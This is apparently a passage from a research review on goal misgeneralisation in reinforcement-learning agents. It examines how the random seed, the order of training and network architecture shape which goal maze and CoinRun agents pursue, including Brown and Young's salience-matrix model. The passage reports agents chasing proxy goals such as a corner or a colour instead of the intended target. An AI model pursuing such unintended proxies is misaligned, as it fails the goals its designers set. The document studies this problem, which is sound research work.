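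If the effect is real, it may come from the convolutional design. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring parts of the image, so a signal from the cheese spreads a short way at a time and passes over walls as easily as along corridors. Halfway through the network, cheese in one corner of the image can still affect only part of each channel. Cheese close to the mouse in the image might therefore influence its moves more easily than cheese further away in the image but the same number of steps away through the maze. The final layers combine information from the whole image, so distant cheese could still have some influence.

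None of the team's experiments tests this hypothesis. One way to test it would be to train a transformer in the same mazes and see whether the effect disappears, since a transformer's attention can connect distant parts of an image in a single layer. The results from the 13 networks are slight evidence against the hypothesis, because all 13 had the same convolutional design, yet four showed either no effect or the opposite one. With so few mazes per network, though, this could be noise.

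The network's design is even less help in explaining why the cheese's distance from the corner matters. One reader found this effect surprising because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. Turner replied that, by the same argument, any preference the mouse has for the top right would also be surprising.

The team also didn't compare the trained network with the same network before training, or with one of a substantially different design. Turner mentioned in a comment, without giving figures, that Ulisse Mini, a member of the team, had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. He also mentioned a version with a quarter as many channels per layer, which learned to reach the cheese every time in training, but he didn't say how it chose between cheese and corner in other mazes.

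### Predictions made in advance

Before publishing any results, TurnTrout described the training set-up in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to predict what the mouse would do. Most who answered expected it to head for the top right unless the cheese was nearby or lay near that corner. One reader, who had already heard a little about the results, reasoned that a convolutional network could easily learn a rule such as "go to nearby cheese" that worked anywhere in the image. This reader also expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance through the maze. Shard theory and the network's design therefore led to the same prediction, so even a clear effect of straight-line distance wouldn't favour either explanation.

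Another reader did better than the team on one question. This reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would favour cheese near the corner, but only a 35% chance that a decision square near the corner would make cheese-seeking more likely. Readers agreed less about what was happening inside the network. One gave an 80% chance that it planned towards a single objective, while another gave that a 10% chance and thought it 60% likely that the network had several goals that depended on context.

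A debate in the comments on Peli Grietzer's analysis addressed the role of architecture more directly. A reader predicted that the split between cheese and corner would largely disappear in a stronger agent such as DreamerV3, which first learns a model of its environment, then trains one network to choose actions and another to judge how well things are going. The reader gave even odds that DreamerV3, if trained on Langosco's mazes, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner expected it to learn faster but still miss some of the cheese. He would be "somewhat surprised" by more than 90% and "very surprised" by more than 99%.

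Nobody appears to have published the result of this experiment. Turner said the result wouldn't make much difference to shard theory as an account of language models. It would also be hard to interpret, since DreamerV3 differs from the original agent in its learning algorithm as well as its architecture. If DreamerV3 always sought the cheese, the cause could be its memory, its model of the maze or the way it learns. Comparing a convolutional network and a transformer trained with the same algorithm would better isolate the effect of architecture.

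The same reader also expected that a small change to the training mazes, such as also allowing cheese in the bottom-right corner, would produce a pure cheese-seeker. Turner doubted this for many small changes, but thought that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares might well produce something closer to one. Both were predicting goals from the reward schedule, but their predictions differed.

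### How far does the cheese's influence reach?

Later experiments on the same network used 15-by-15 mazes without inner walls. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner, and had no obvious preferred direction in the middle of the maze. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves near it but had little effect far away. The cheese affected the network's activity most in the late layers, and this effect had largely faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally.

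Simple decoders could nevertheless detect from almost every layer whether the maze contained cheese, even when the mouse was too far away to react to it. This fits the idea of a shard that is active only in some contexts. It also rules out the simplest version of the locality hypothesis, in which the network keeps no information about distant cheese. But a decoder that reads a whole layer can pick up the signal anywhere in it, so the signal might still not reach the parts of the network that deal with the mouse's surroundings. Mazes without cheese are also very unlike the ones in training.

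*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, found channels near the end of the network that seem to serve both the cheese goal and the corner goal. One of them, channel 121, was highly active in training-like mazes when the route to the cheese led upwards. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still usually went up when this channel was highly active, but the cheese was often in another direction. Intervening on the channel raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. In training, going up towards the cheese and going up towards the corner were nearly always the same move, so training put little pressure on the network to form separate circuits for them. The behaviour may look like two shards in conflict even though the two goals share some channels.

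A 2025 experiment looked for goals in a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent had trained for a billion steps, earning rewards for achievements such as making tools and fighting monsters. Decoders could use its internal activity to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather, but decoders given only the game state did about as well. Attempts to use the decoders to steer the agent towards other goals also failed. The experiment found no sign of a general planning process that could be redirected towards a new goal.

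Changing the weights was more successful. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, for example only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the copy on the new task. Adding the weights for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both. The experimenter interpreted these weights as reflexes that are tied to particular goals and can be strengthened separately.

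This supports part of shard theory in a network that isn't convolutional, and the new rewards clearly caused the change. The original agent could already fight, gather and build, though, so the new rewards may mostly have strengthened existing reflexes. Repeating the extra training with five environment seeds changed many of the same weights each time. But all five runs started from the same trained agent, so they don't show whether a different starting network would have developed the same reflexes.

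### Following goals through training

These experiments all examined finished agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research does the same. *Position* (2026) makes a related criticism of language model research, that researchers who find a circuit in one model usually don't know whether it was there earlier in training or would appear with another random seed. The same is true of the mouse's 11 cheese channels.

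*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* offers a "wild guess" that the mouse may have first learned to go to the corner and then gradually learned to go to the cheese, with training stopping once it always succeeded, before the first goal had disappeared. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports this order in a similar 15-layer convolutional agent. The agent trained in an open 11-by-11 room where the cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. In the illustrated run, it first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each stage lasted a while and then gave way quite suddenly to the next.

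Their explanation gives both reward and the network a role. They analysed an idealised learner that assigns each policy a cost:

cost = n × G + λ × log n

Here n is the number of episodes seen so far, and G is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The last quantity, λ, measures the policy's complexity and depends on how the network's weights can produce it. The learner favours the policy with the lowest cost. Suppose that corner-seeking has more regret than cheese-seeking, by δG, but is simpler by δλ. The learner then switches from the corner to the cheese when

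n / log n = δλ / δG

With invented values of 20 for δλ and 0.05 for δG, the switch comes after about 3,200 episodes. If cheese away from the corner is half as common, δG falls to 0.025 and the switch comes after about 7,100. If the cheese is always in the corner, δG is zero and the learner keeps the simpler policy however long it trains. On this account, the goal depends on reward and architecture together, so it can't really be attributed to either alone.

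Nobody has yet proved how closely real training follows this idealised learner. But Elliott and colleagues found that estimated complexity rose sharply whenever regret fell, as the idealised learner predicts. The first stage also had similar complexity across 25 seeds.

The formula also suggests that a corner goal should be hard to remove when it reduces reward in few episodes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found this in walled mazes with a similar network. They varied the share of training mazes in which seeking the corner would lose the agent reward. With standard training, the agent kept heading for the corner until this share reached about 10%. If 1% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, an agent that always goes to the corner still earns at least 99% of the maximum average reward.

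In another of their tasks, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the agent could learn to seek the dish instead. Separating the two in only 1% of mazes was enough to train an agent to seek the cheese. The two tasks used the same network design, so the share of mazes that penalise the wrong goal can't be the whole explanation. A dish and a corner also differ in how the network perceives them and in how hard they are to reach.

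Abdel Sadek and colleagues also changed the outcome by changing which mazes the agent trained on. They tested methods that repeatedly return the agent to mazes where its reward falls furthest short of the maximum possible. In the corner task, these methods produced agents that sought the cheese even when it was outside the corner in only 1% of the original mazes. Extra reinforcement in mazes that separated the cheese from the corner thus determined which goal the agent learned, as shard theory would predict.

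None of this work follows an individual circuit through training. Elliott and colleagues tracked the agent's behaviour and the complexity of its policy, and found that complexity kept slowly falling in the final stage of every run while behaviour barely changed. The weights behind a goal can evidently keep changing after the goal has settled. Nobody seems to have traced the maze network's cheese channels back through training, so it is unclear whether the channels existed before the mouse began to seek cheese or developed along with that goal.

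## Can the random seed alone change what an agent pursues?

The cheese-seeking mouse was one network from one training run. Testing whether the same training would produce the same goal again requires repeating it many times and changing only the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training more than 1,000 maze agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They started from an earlier result that had looked much the same across seeds.

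### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported the earlier result in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in mazes where only a yellow diagonal line gave reward, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Colour therefore seemed to matter more than shape. They reported that this preference was consistent across several seeds. They thought that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm favour a proxy.

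Ramanauskas and Şimşek got the same preference when they reran the original code, but they noticed a flaw in the test. The mazes had up to 25 squares on a side, and the software shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across for the agent. This erased the line completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that can't see the red line has little reason to go to it, so the 89% is weaker evidence of a preference for colour than it looks. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

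Their simplified version removes these problems. Every maze is 5 by 5, the objects have pure colours, and there are no dead ends, so the agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. Reaching either object ends the test episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of runs practical. The first agent they trained on yellow lines again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

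### A hundred agents, one reward rule

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents on the yellow line for 10 million steps each, with the same reward, algorithm and convolutional design, varying only the seed. They tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a randomly moving one about 96, so episode length distinguishes an agent with a different goal from one that cannot navigate.

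An agent with only one goal will sometimes step on the other object by accident. In a test of how often this happens, an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. Choosing an object 80% of the time therefore counts as a full preference for it in the study.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but still navigated well. When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others kept going to the gem. Most agents in both groups still navigated well. With a blue line, the agents favoured the gem, and some navigated much worse.

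The original result was therefore consistent across seeds partly because of the colour of the test line. If Langosco and colleagues had used a green line, they would probably have found that different seeds produced different goals.

### Which colour channel does an agent use?

The agent's input is three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects appear in the three channels as follows.

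| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that an agent learns to detect the goal through a particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. To an agent that relies on the red channel, a red line looks exactly like the object it trained on, so it goes to the line. With a green line, the choices are reversed. An apparent preference for colour or shape may just result from which channel the agent uses.

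This doesn't yet explain why the green line divided the agents in the first experiment and the red line mostly didn't. The researchers suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The training backgrounds may therefore have shifted the odds between the two goals. But the test backgrounds changed too, so some of the difference may come from how visible the objects were during the test.

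The black-background agents also chose between a red line and a green line. Each is the yellow line with one channel removed, so the choice is a fairly direct measure of which channel an agent relies on. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. In a regression by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

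### What the channels leave unexplained

They had expected a closer fit, and measurement noise is too small to explain the remaining 44% of the variance. With 1,000 test mazes, chance typically moves an agent's percentage by no more than about 1.6 points. The R² may even overstate how well the explanation fits, because the red line appears in both tests. Anything that made an agent less likely to approach red lines would affect both scores, whether or not it had to do with channels.

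Shape must also play some part. Many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, although an agent that responded only to brightness in the green channel would find them equally attractive. Agent-8894 (the number is its seed) preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it used only the green channel, it would have chosen the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it learned both colour and shape, and that shape influenced its choices more.

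Another experiment is harder to fit into Ramanauskas and Şimşek's account. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal, so they expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. The result is a bigger problem for their account than the modest R², because the seed changed the goal even though the agents had only one channel to learn from.

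In another test, the same agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one. Some chose red more than 80% of the time, which is more often than even a full preference for red would produce. They seem to have been steering around the other line, perhaps because their networks processed it like a wall. A yellow line also has a green component, so some agents may have avoided it and chosen the red gem for that reason, but nobody has tested this.

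### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 didn't prefer a white line to a yellow one, so they seemed to ignore the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had single-channel colours, but strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-2505 navigated well in every test and had no colour preference.

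A single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so the "one in 500" figure is imprecise. A search through so many measurements is also bound to turn up some oddities, but Agent-439's preference held across 1,000 mazes, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of testing. If such an agent appears once in 500 runs, a study with 15 seeds has only about a 3% chance of including one.

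These results also count against the simplest version of the channel explanation. If each agent had picked one of the three channels at random, about a third would rely on blue. A yellow line on black is invisible in the blue channel, so those agents should have gone to the white gem instead. Only one capable agent in 512 strongly preferred the gem. Most agents must combine channels, or something about these mazes makes blue hard to use.

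### Content without selection

The yellow-line agents all had the same reward rule, so the rule alone can't have determined their goals. On a black background, the yellow line always appears in both the red and green channels, so tracking either channel earns full reward, as in the earlier two-feature example.

The targets are still clearly connected to reward. Whenever an agent reached its goal in training, there was a line in both the red and green channels. Reward history can therefore explain the content of a goal (why an agent pursues something that shares features with a yellow line, and not a particular corner) without explaining its selection (why one agent goes to green lines and another goes to red ones).

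Many agents had no strong preference between red and green, which also fits Udell's view that every useful proxy gains some influence. The agents that strongly favoured one colour fit that view less well, unless the other channel influenced them too weakly for these tests to detect.

Most of the outliers' preferences could still be traced to what earned them reward. White contains red, green and blue, so Agent-439's white gem and Agent-2875's purple lines both share features with the white line they were rewarded for. So do the blue lines that two other white-line agents very strongly preferred.

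Agent-1983's preferences are difficult to explain by reward history alone. It trained on red lines against a black background, where blue never marked the goal. Yet it slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, and it competently pursued the blue line when the alternative was a green one. Reward may have taught it to pursue lines of any colour, which would explain why it preferred the blue line to the red gem, but not why it chose blue over green, since neither colour had marked the goal.

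The red line couldn't have trained the weights that read the blue channel, because a weight doesn't change when its input is zero. The preference for blue probably came from the initial weights, or from updates involving other parts of the picture that contain some blue. So reward explains why this agent pursues a line, but apparently not why it prefers a blue one. Whether reward history determined what the agent pursues then depends on how similar a blue line is to a red one, which is the sunflower problem again.

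### Initial weights or training mazes?

In all these experiments the seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Separate seeds for the two, as in the designs described earlier, could answer this, and a run takes only 40 minutes, but no published study seems to have used them for these agents.

Research on models that don't learn from reward suggests that initial weights and the order of the training data could both matter. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the two had about equally large effects on how models handled unfamiliar inputs. In the most extreme cases, changing one or the other moved accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

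The effects of initial weights and data order may also be impossible to separate. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, identical except for seed, on statements about the positions of cities, then taught each one a new task. The models did almost equally well in the first phase, but their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities in the new task ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park then took ten of the runs and combined their initial weights with one another's data orders. A run's original score predicted neither how its weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other weights. If the maze agents behave similarly, most of the variation between seeds would come from the interaction between initial weights and mazes.

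If the training mazes turned out to be responsible, reward history would explain what each trained agent pursues, but the deciding factor would still be an unplanned detail of the mazes' layout.

The study also used only one architecture, so it can't show whether another would produce the same spread of goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some evidence in a further experiment with the cheese and the dish. The two objects were interchangeable as goals, except that the agent's input showed the cheese in one channel and the dish in six. The experiment varied the number of dish channels from one to six. With one, standard training was fairly resistant to producing dish-seekers, even when few training mazes separated the two objects. Adding channels made dish-seekers significantly more likely. The way input reaches a network is part of its architecture as defined here, so this is direct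 evidence that architecture can influence which goal forms while the rewards stay the same.

Other studies of maze agents give less evidence about the seed. Brown and Young, who found that shape outweighs colour in their mazes, trained each agent with a single seed. Elliott and colleagues used 14 or 15 seeds for each version of their open-room task. In the version where the cheese could be anywhere in 70% of episodes, some runs went through the stage of heading for the corner and others skipped it. The seed therefore changed how those agents came to seek the cheese, and it could have changed their goal too if training had stopped partway. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple underspecified environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that which one they pursued was "often inexplicable". Dorn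 and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment trigger one goal or another.

Seeds can also matter when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward rules, using three seeds for each. The measured effect on the model's behaviour varied more between seeds than between the two rules, and under one rule it was positive for two seeds and negative for the third. Six runs are too few to show how common such reversals are, but they suggest that comparing rules with only one run each is unreliable.

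## How well does training history predict an agent's goals?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the reward rule fixed and varied the seed, which showed how much chance can affect the outcome. Other experiments vary what an agent trains on and check whether its goals change predictably. An early one used CoinRun, a simple video game.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They sometimes hit the coin by accident, so counting coins overstates how well they pursued it. When a 2023 paper titled *CoinRun* repeated the experiment,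 the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The more often this happened, the less often the trained agents ran past the coin to the end. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum version of this work, noticed that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but that the agents also died or got stuck more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents that failed before they could show which goal they had.

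Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got similar results with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten seeds. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agents earned almost the same reward in tests whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they weren't steering towards it. When the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level in training, the agents learned to go for coins anywhere in the level, although they had never been rewarded in the first 80%.

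The same kind of change in what accompanied reward changed the goal in the same direction in two rather different set-ups. This is good evidence that reward history matters, but it doesn't provide a way to predict goals. The cheese-seeking mouse also trained with some variety, since its cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block, and it was still attracted to the corner. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that knowing two goals fit the training isn't enough to predict which one will form. They say this requires understanding the network's inductive biases. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end because the actions are simple, since it just keeps moving right.

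A new reward also has little effect if it favours the same behaviour as the old one in the training situations. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained simulated mice to find cheese in the top-right region of a maze. For the last third of training, they replaced the usual reward with one based on a language model's judgements of which of two runs was better. The judged runs came from mazes with cheese anywhere, but the mice continued to train in the original mazes. The new reward made the mice better at finding cheese elsewhere for seven sizes of the training region. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same corner square, because seeking the cheese and seeking the corner then led to the same runs.

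### Testing 298 maze agents

Brown and Young tried to predict agents' preferences from a description of their training alone. The agents learned to reach one of 12 goal objects, which were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, with each copy assigned one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents, whose training sequences included distractors, brought the total to 298.

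The tests covered every pair of 24 objects, including the unfamiliar green ones and the two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. They used 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs, for more than eight million episodes in total.

These agents never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' scores predicts how likely each is to win. If an agent's preferences are coherent, one score for each of the 24 objects should be enough to predict its choices in all 276 pairs. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near ties. An agent therefore seems to be attracted to each object by a roughly fixed amount, whatever the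 alternative. The result doesn't show whether the attraction comes from one circuit or several.

Preferences also carried over from one stage of training to the next. An agent that learned to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, attraction to features that appeared only in the first goal remained much stronger than in similar agents that had never trained on those features. Agents trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object.

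The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. Agents that first learned to seek a red object of another shape, and then trained on red crosses, came to value crosses much less than agents that trained on red crosses from the start. Instead, they became more attracted to red. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light, for example, learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light. Blocking resembles gradient starvation, because learning the colour in the first stage limited how much the agents learned about the shape in the second. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some training curves it didn't, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new goal and had little left to learn.

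Blocking makes the order of training matter. When a cross shared its colour with another goal, agents often valued crosses much less if they trained on the cross second than if they trained on it first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

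The model describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. Another list, w, holds the ten latent values that represent what the agent has learned so far. A ten-by-ten matrix S, the salience matrix, connects the two, so that an object's value to the agent is

v = φ · S w

If the object is alone in the maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability p, the logistic function of its value v. With two objects, the probability that the agent chooses a given one is the logistic function of that object's value minus the other's, ignoring episodes in which the agent reaches neither.

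Training on a goal moves w in small steps that increase p, plus a bonus for leaving some randomness in the agent's behaviour. A number τ sets the size of the bonus. Each step is proportional to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

where φ, v and p belong to the training goal and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The direction of the step, Sᵀφ, is the same throughout the stage. The other two factors are single numbers that affect only its size. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so a trained goal ends with a value of 1.43, which means that the modelled agent reaches it about 81% of the time.

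If training continues until then, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] × Sᵀφ

With two latent values instead of ten, the settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ would lie on a straight line, and training would move w to the nearest point on it. With ten, the line becomes a hyperplane, and the move is called a projection. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and the second stage of training starts where the first ended. Because each move is the shortest possible, it leaves most of what the agent learned earlier in place.

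The same equation gives the change in the value of any other object, φ′:

v′_new = v′_old + [(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)] × (1/τ − v_old)

This formula cleanly separates the two explanations. The last bracket is how much the agent still has to learn about the goal, which depends on its history. The fraction in front is how similar the other object is to the goal, which depends only on S. Each stage of training affects later ones by changing how much is left to learn.

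Brown and Young fitted the 57 adjustable numbers in S, τ and the starting value of w to the agents' choices, using the same values for every agent. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ show how strongly each feature drives learning: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 each for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which is also the colour of the walls. These entries correspond to the squared gains in the earlier example with the yellow line. The off-diagonal entries show how training on one feature affects another. For example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive and rings less attractive.

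### Working through the model

Putting the fitted numbers into the equations gives the following values for three features. An object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 |

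The value of red stays negative after training on red crosses alone because the fitted model starts every agent with a mild aversion to all objects. Training raises the value of red from −1.11 to −0.19, but it raises the value of the cross shape about twice as much.

The third row shows blocking. After training on red diamonds, red is already worth 0.67, so less of the value of a red cross is left to learn, and the cross shape ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63. With the order reversed, the cross shape ends at 1.30. The model therefore predicts that each agent will prefer the goal it learned first. Given a choice between a red cross and a red diamond, the agent that started with diamonds would choose the diamond 61% of the time, and the agent that started with crosses would choose the cross 73% of the time.

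If the similarity between the two goals is close to zero, as with a blue diamond followed by a red cross, training on the red cross lowers the value of the blue diamond only from 1.43 to 1.17. The agent would then choose the new goal over the old one just 57% of the time. In the model, this is why early goals persist.

A distractor adds a term that lowers the value of its features. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor a black cross. Reward then raises the value of red and lowers the value of black. It raises the value of the cross shape in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches neither object, because the two effects otherwise cancel. Once the agent always reaches one of them, training no longer makes crosses more attractive, but it continues to favour red until the agent reliably chooses the red cross. The model fitted only to agents trained without distractors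 predicted the preferences of agents trained with them almost as well as the model fitted to all the agents.

The model is sometimes wrong. For the agent trained only on red diamonds, it gives redness and diamond shape nearly equal value, but the real agent strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

### How much does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young compared their model with versions that each leave something out. The error in the table measures how far the predicted shares of the three outcomes (reaching one object, the other or neither) are from the actual ones, so perfect predictions would have an error of zero.

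| Model | Error on training sequences it wasn't fitted to | Error on two-stage agents after fitting one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Ignores similarity between different features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless (uses only the last stage) | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The memoryless model does much worse than the full one, so knowing only what an agent trained on most recently isn't enough. When fitted to all the data, the full model correctly predicts which of two objects an agent prefers 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the memoryless model, excluding near ties. With this fit, the full model's error is 0.151, while a model with the ideal feature values for each agent would still have an error of 0.125. A short description of training therefore provides about 89% of the improvement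 over random guessing that any additive model of this kind could achieve.

Order improves the predictions surprisingly little. In the first column, ignoring it increases the error by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. This seems hard to reconcile with the strong effects of order that Brown and Young found. They suggest that order explains only a small part of the overall variation and that their model may not fully capture its effects.

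Another reason is that order has few chances to matter in this experiment. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 trained on two goals with nothing in common and 8 trained on the same object twice. The order effects appeared in the other 40, which trained on goals that shared exactly one feature. Averaging over all the agents and test pairs dilutes these effects.

The second column is a better test of order. Agents trained in only one stage have no order to their training, so the full model and the one that ignores order should learn the same numbers from them. Any real difference in how well the two models then predict the two-stage agents comes from how they treat order. Ignoring order increases the error by 9%, far less than the 43% increase from leaving out the first stage.

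This counts against the strongly path-dependent view in Chan's thesis 6. Most of these agents' preferences depended heavily on which goals they trained on and much less on which came first. But the experiment leaves out one important source of path dependence. Each stage had only one rewarding object, which the agents could find easily, so their reward histories closely followed the training schedule and they had little chance to get stuck on one source of reward and miss a better one.

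### What does the salience matrix represent?

For shard theory, this is probably the best evidence so far that someone can work out an agent's goals from its training. Thesis 7 depends on a reliable mapping from training to values, and the model provides one for these mazes. A designer could use it to calculate, for example, that training on red crosses before red diamonds leaves a stronger attraction to crosses than training in the reverse order.

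The model also helps with the sunflower problem, that one can trace nearly any preference to reward by choosing a convenient standard of similarity. Here SSᵀ sets the standard. Once Brown and Young have fitted it to some agents, they can't adjust it to explain the others, so a wrong prediction counts against the model. No agent trained on circles, but an agent's interest in them can be traced to its training on diamonds by a rule that was fixed before anyone looked at that agent.

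But the rule comes from observing trained networks. The reward schedule doesn't explain why crosses drive learning twice as strongly as red does. Brown and Young interpret SSᵀ as similarity "as judged by the policy network architecture". From an agent's complete reward history alone, we could tell that it had earned reward from red crosses, but not whether it would prefer a blue cross or a red ring. With S, the model predicts that the agent would choose the blue cross 87% of the time. History therefore explains the content of the goal, but explaining selection requires both history and S.

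Even S doesn't isolate the architecture, because it also reflects how the objects look. Red and blue each use one colour channel, and their fitted strengths are almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.8. They should be similar if the input is responsible, since the network treats the two channels alike before training. The learning algorithm could also affect S.

All 298 agents used the same design, and each training sequence was run with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable, because no single matrix could have predicted so many agents' choices if the seed had decided most preferences, as it did for some of the agents trained on yellow lines. But when the model is wrong about an agent, nobody can tell whether the model fails to capture a pattern or the agent would have turned out differently with another seed.

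A natural next step would be to train a transformer on the same sequences and fit a new matrix. If the new matrix closely matched the old one, that would support the claim that values are relatively independent of architecture. If the new matrix differed a lot but predicted the transformer's choices equally well, reward would still shape goals predictably, but the matrix would have to be fitted again for each architecture. Repeating some of the sequences with several seeds would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

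### Why did shape win here and colour elsewhere?

Brown and Young found that their agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. They attribute this to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which earlier studies of image classification had found to favour shape. But agents in the earlier mazes also used convolutional networks, and they seemed to favour colour. Koch and colleagues ran the well-known test with the yellow gem and the red line, and they also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star.

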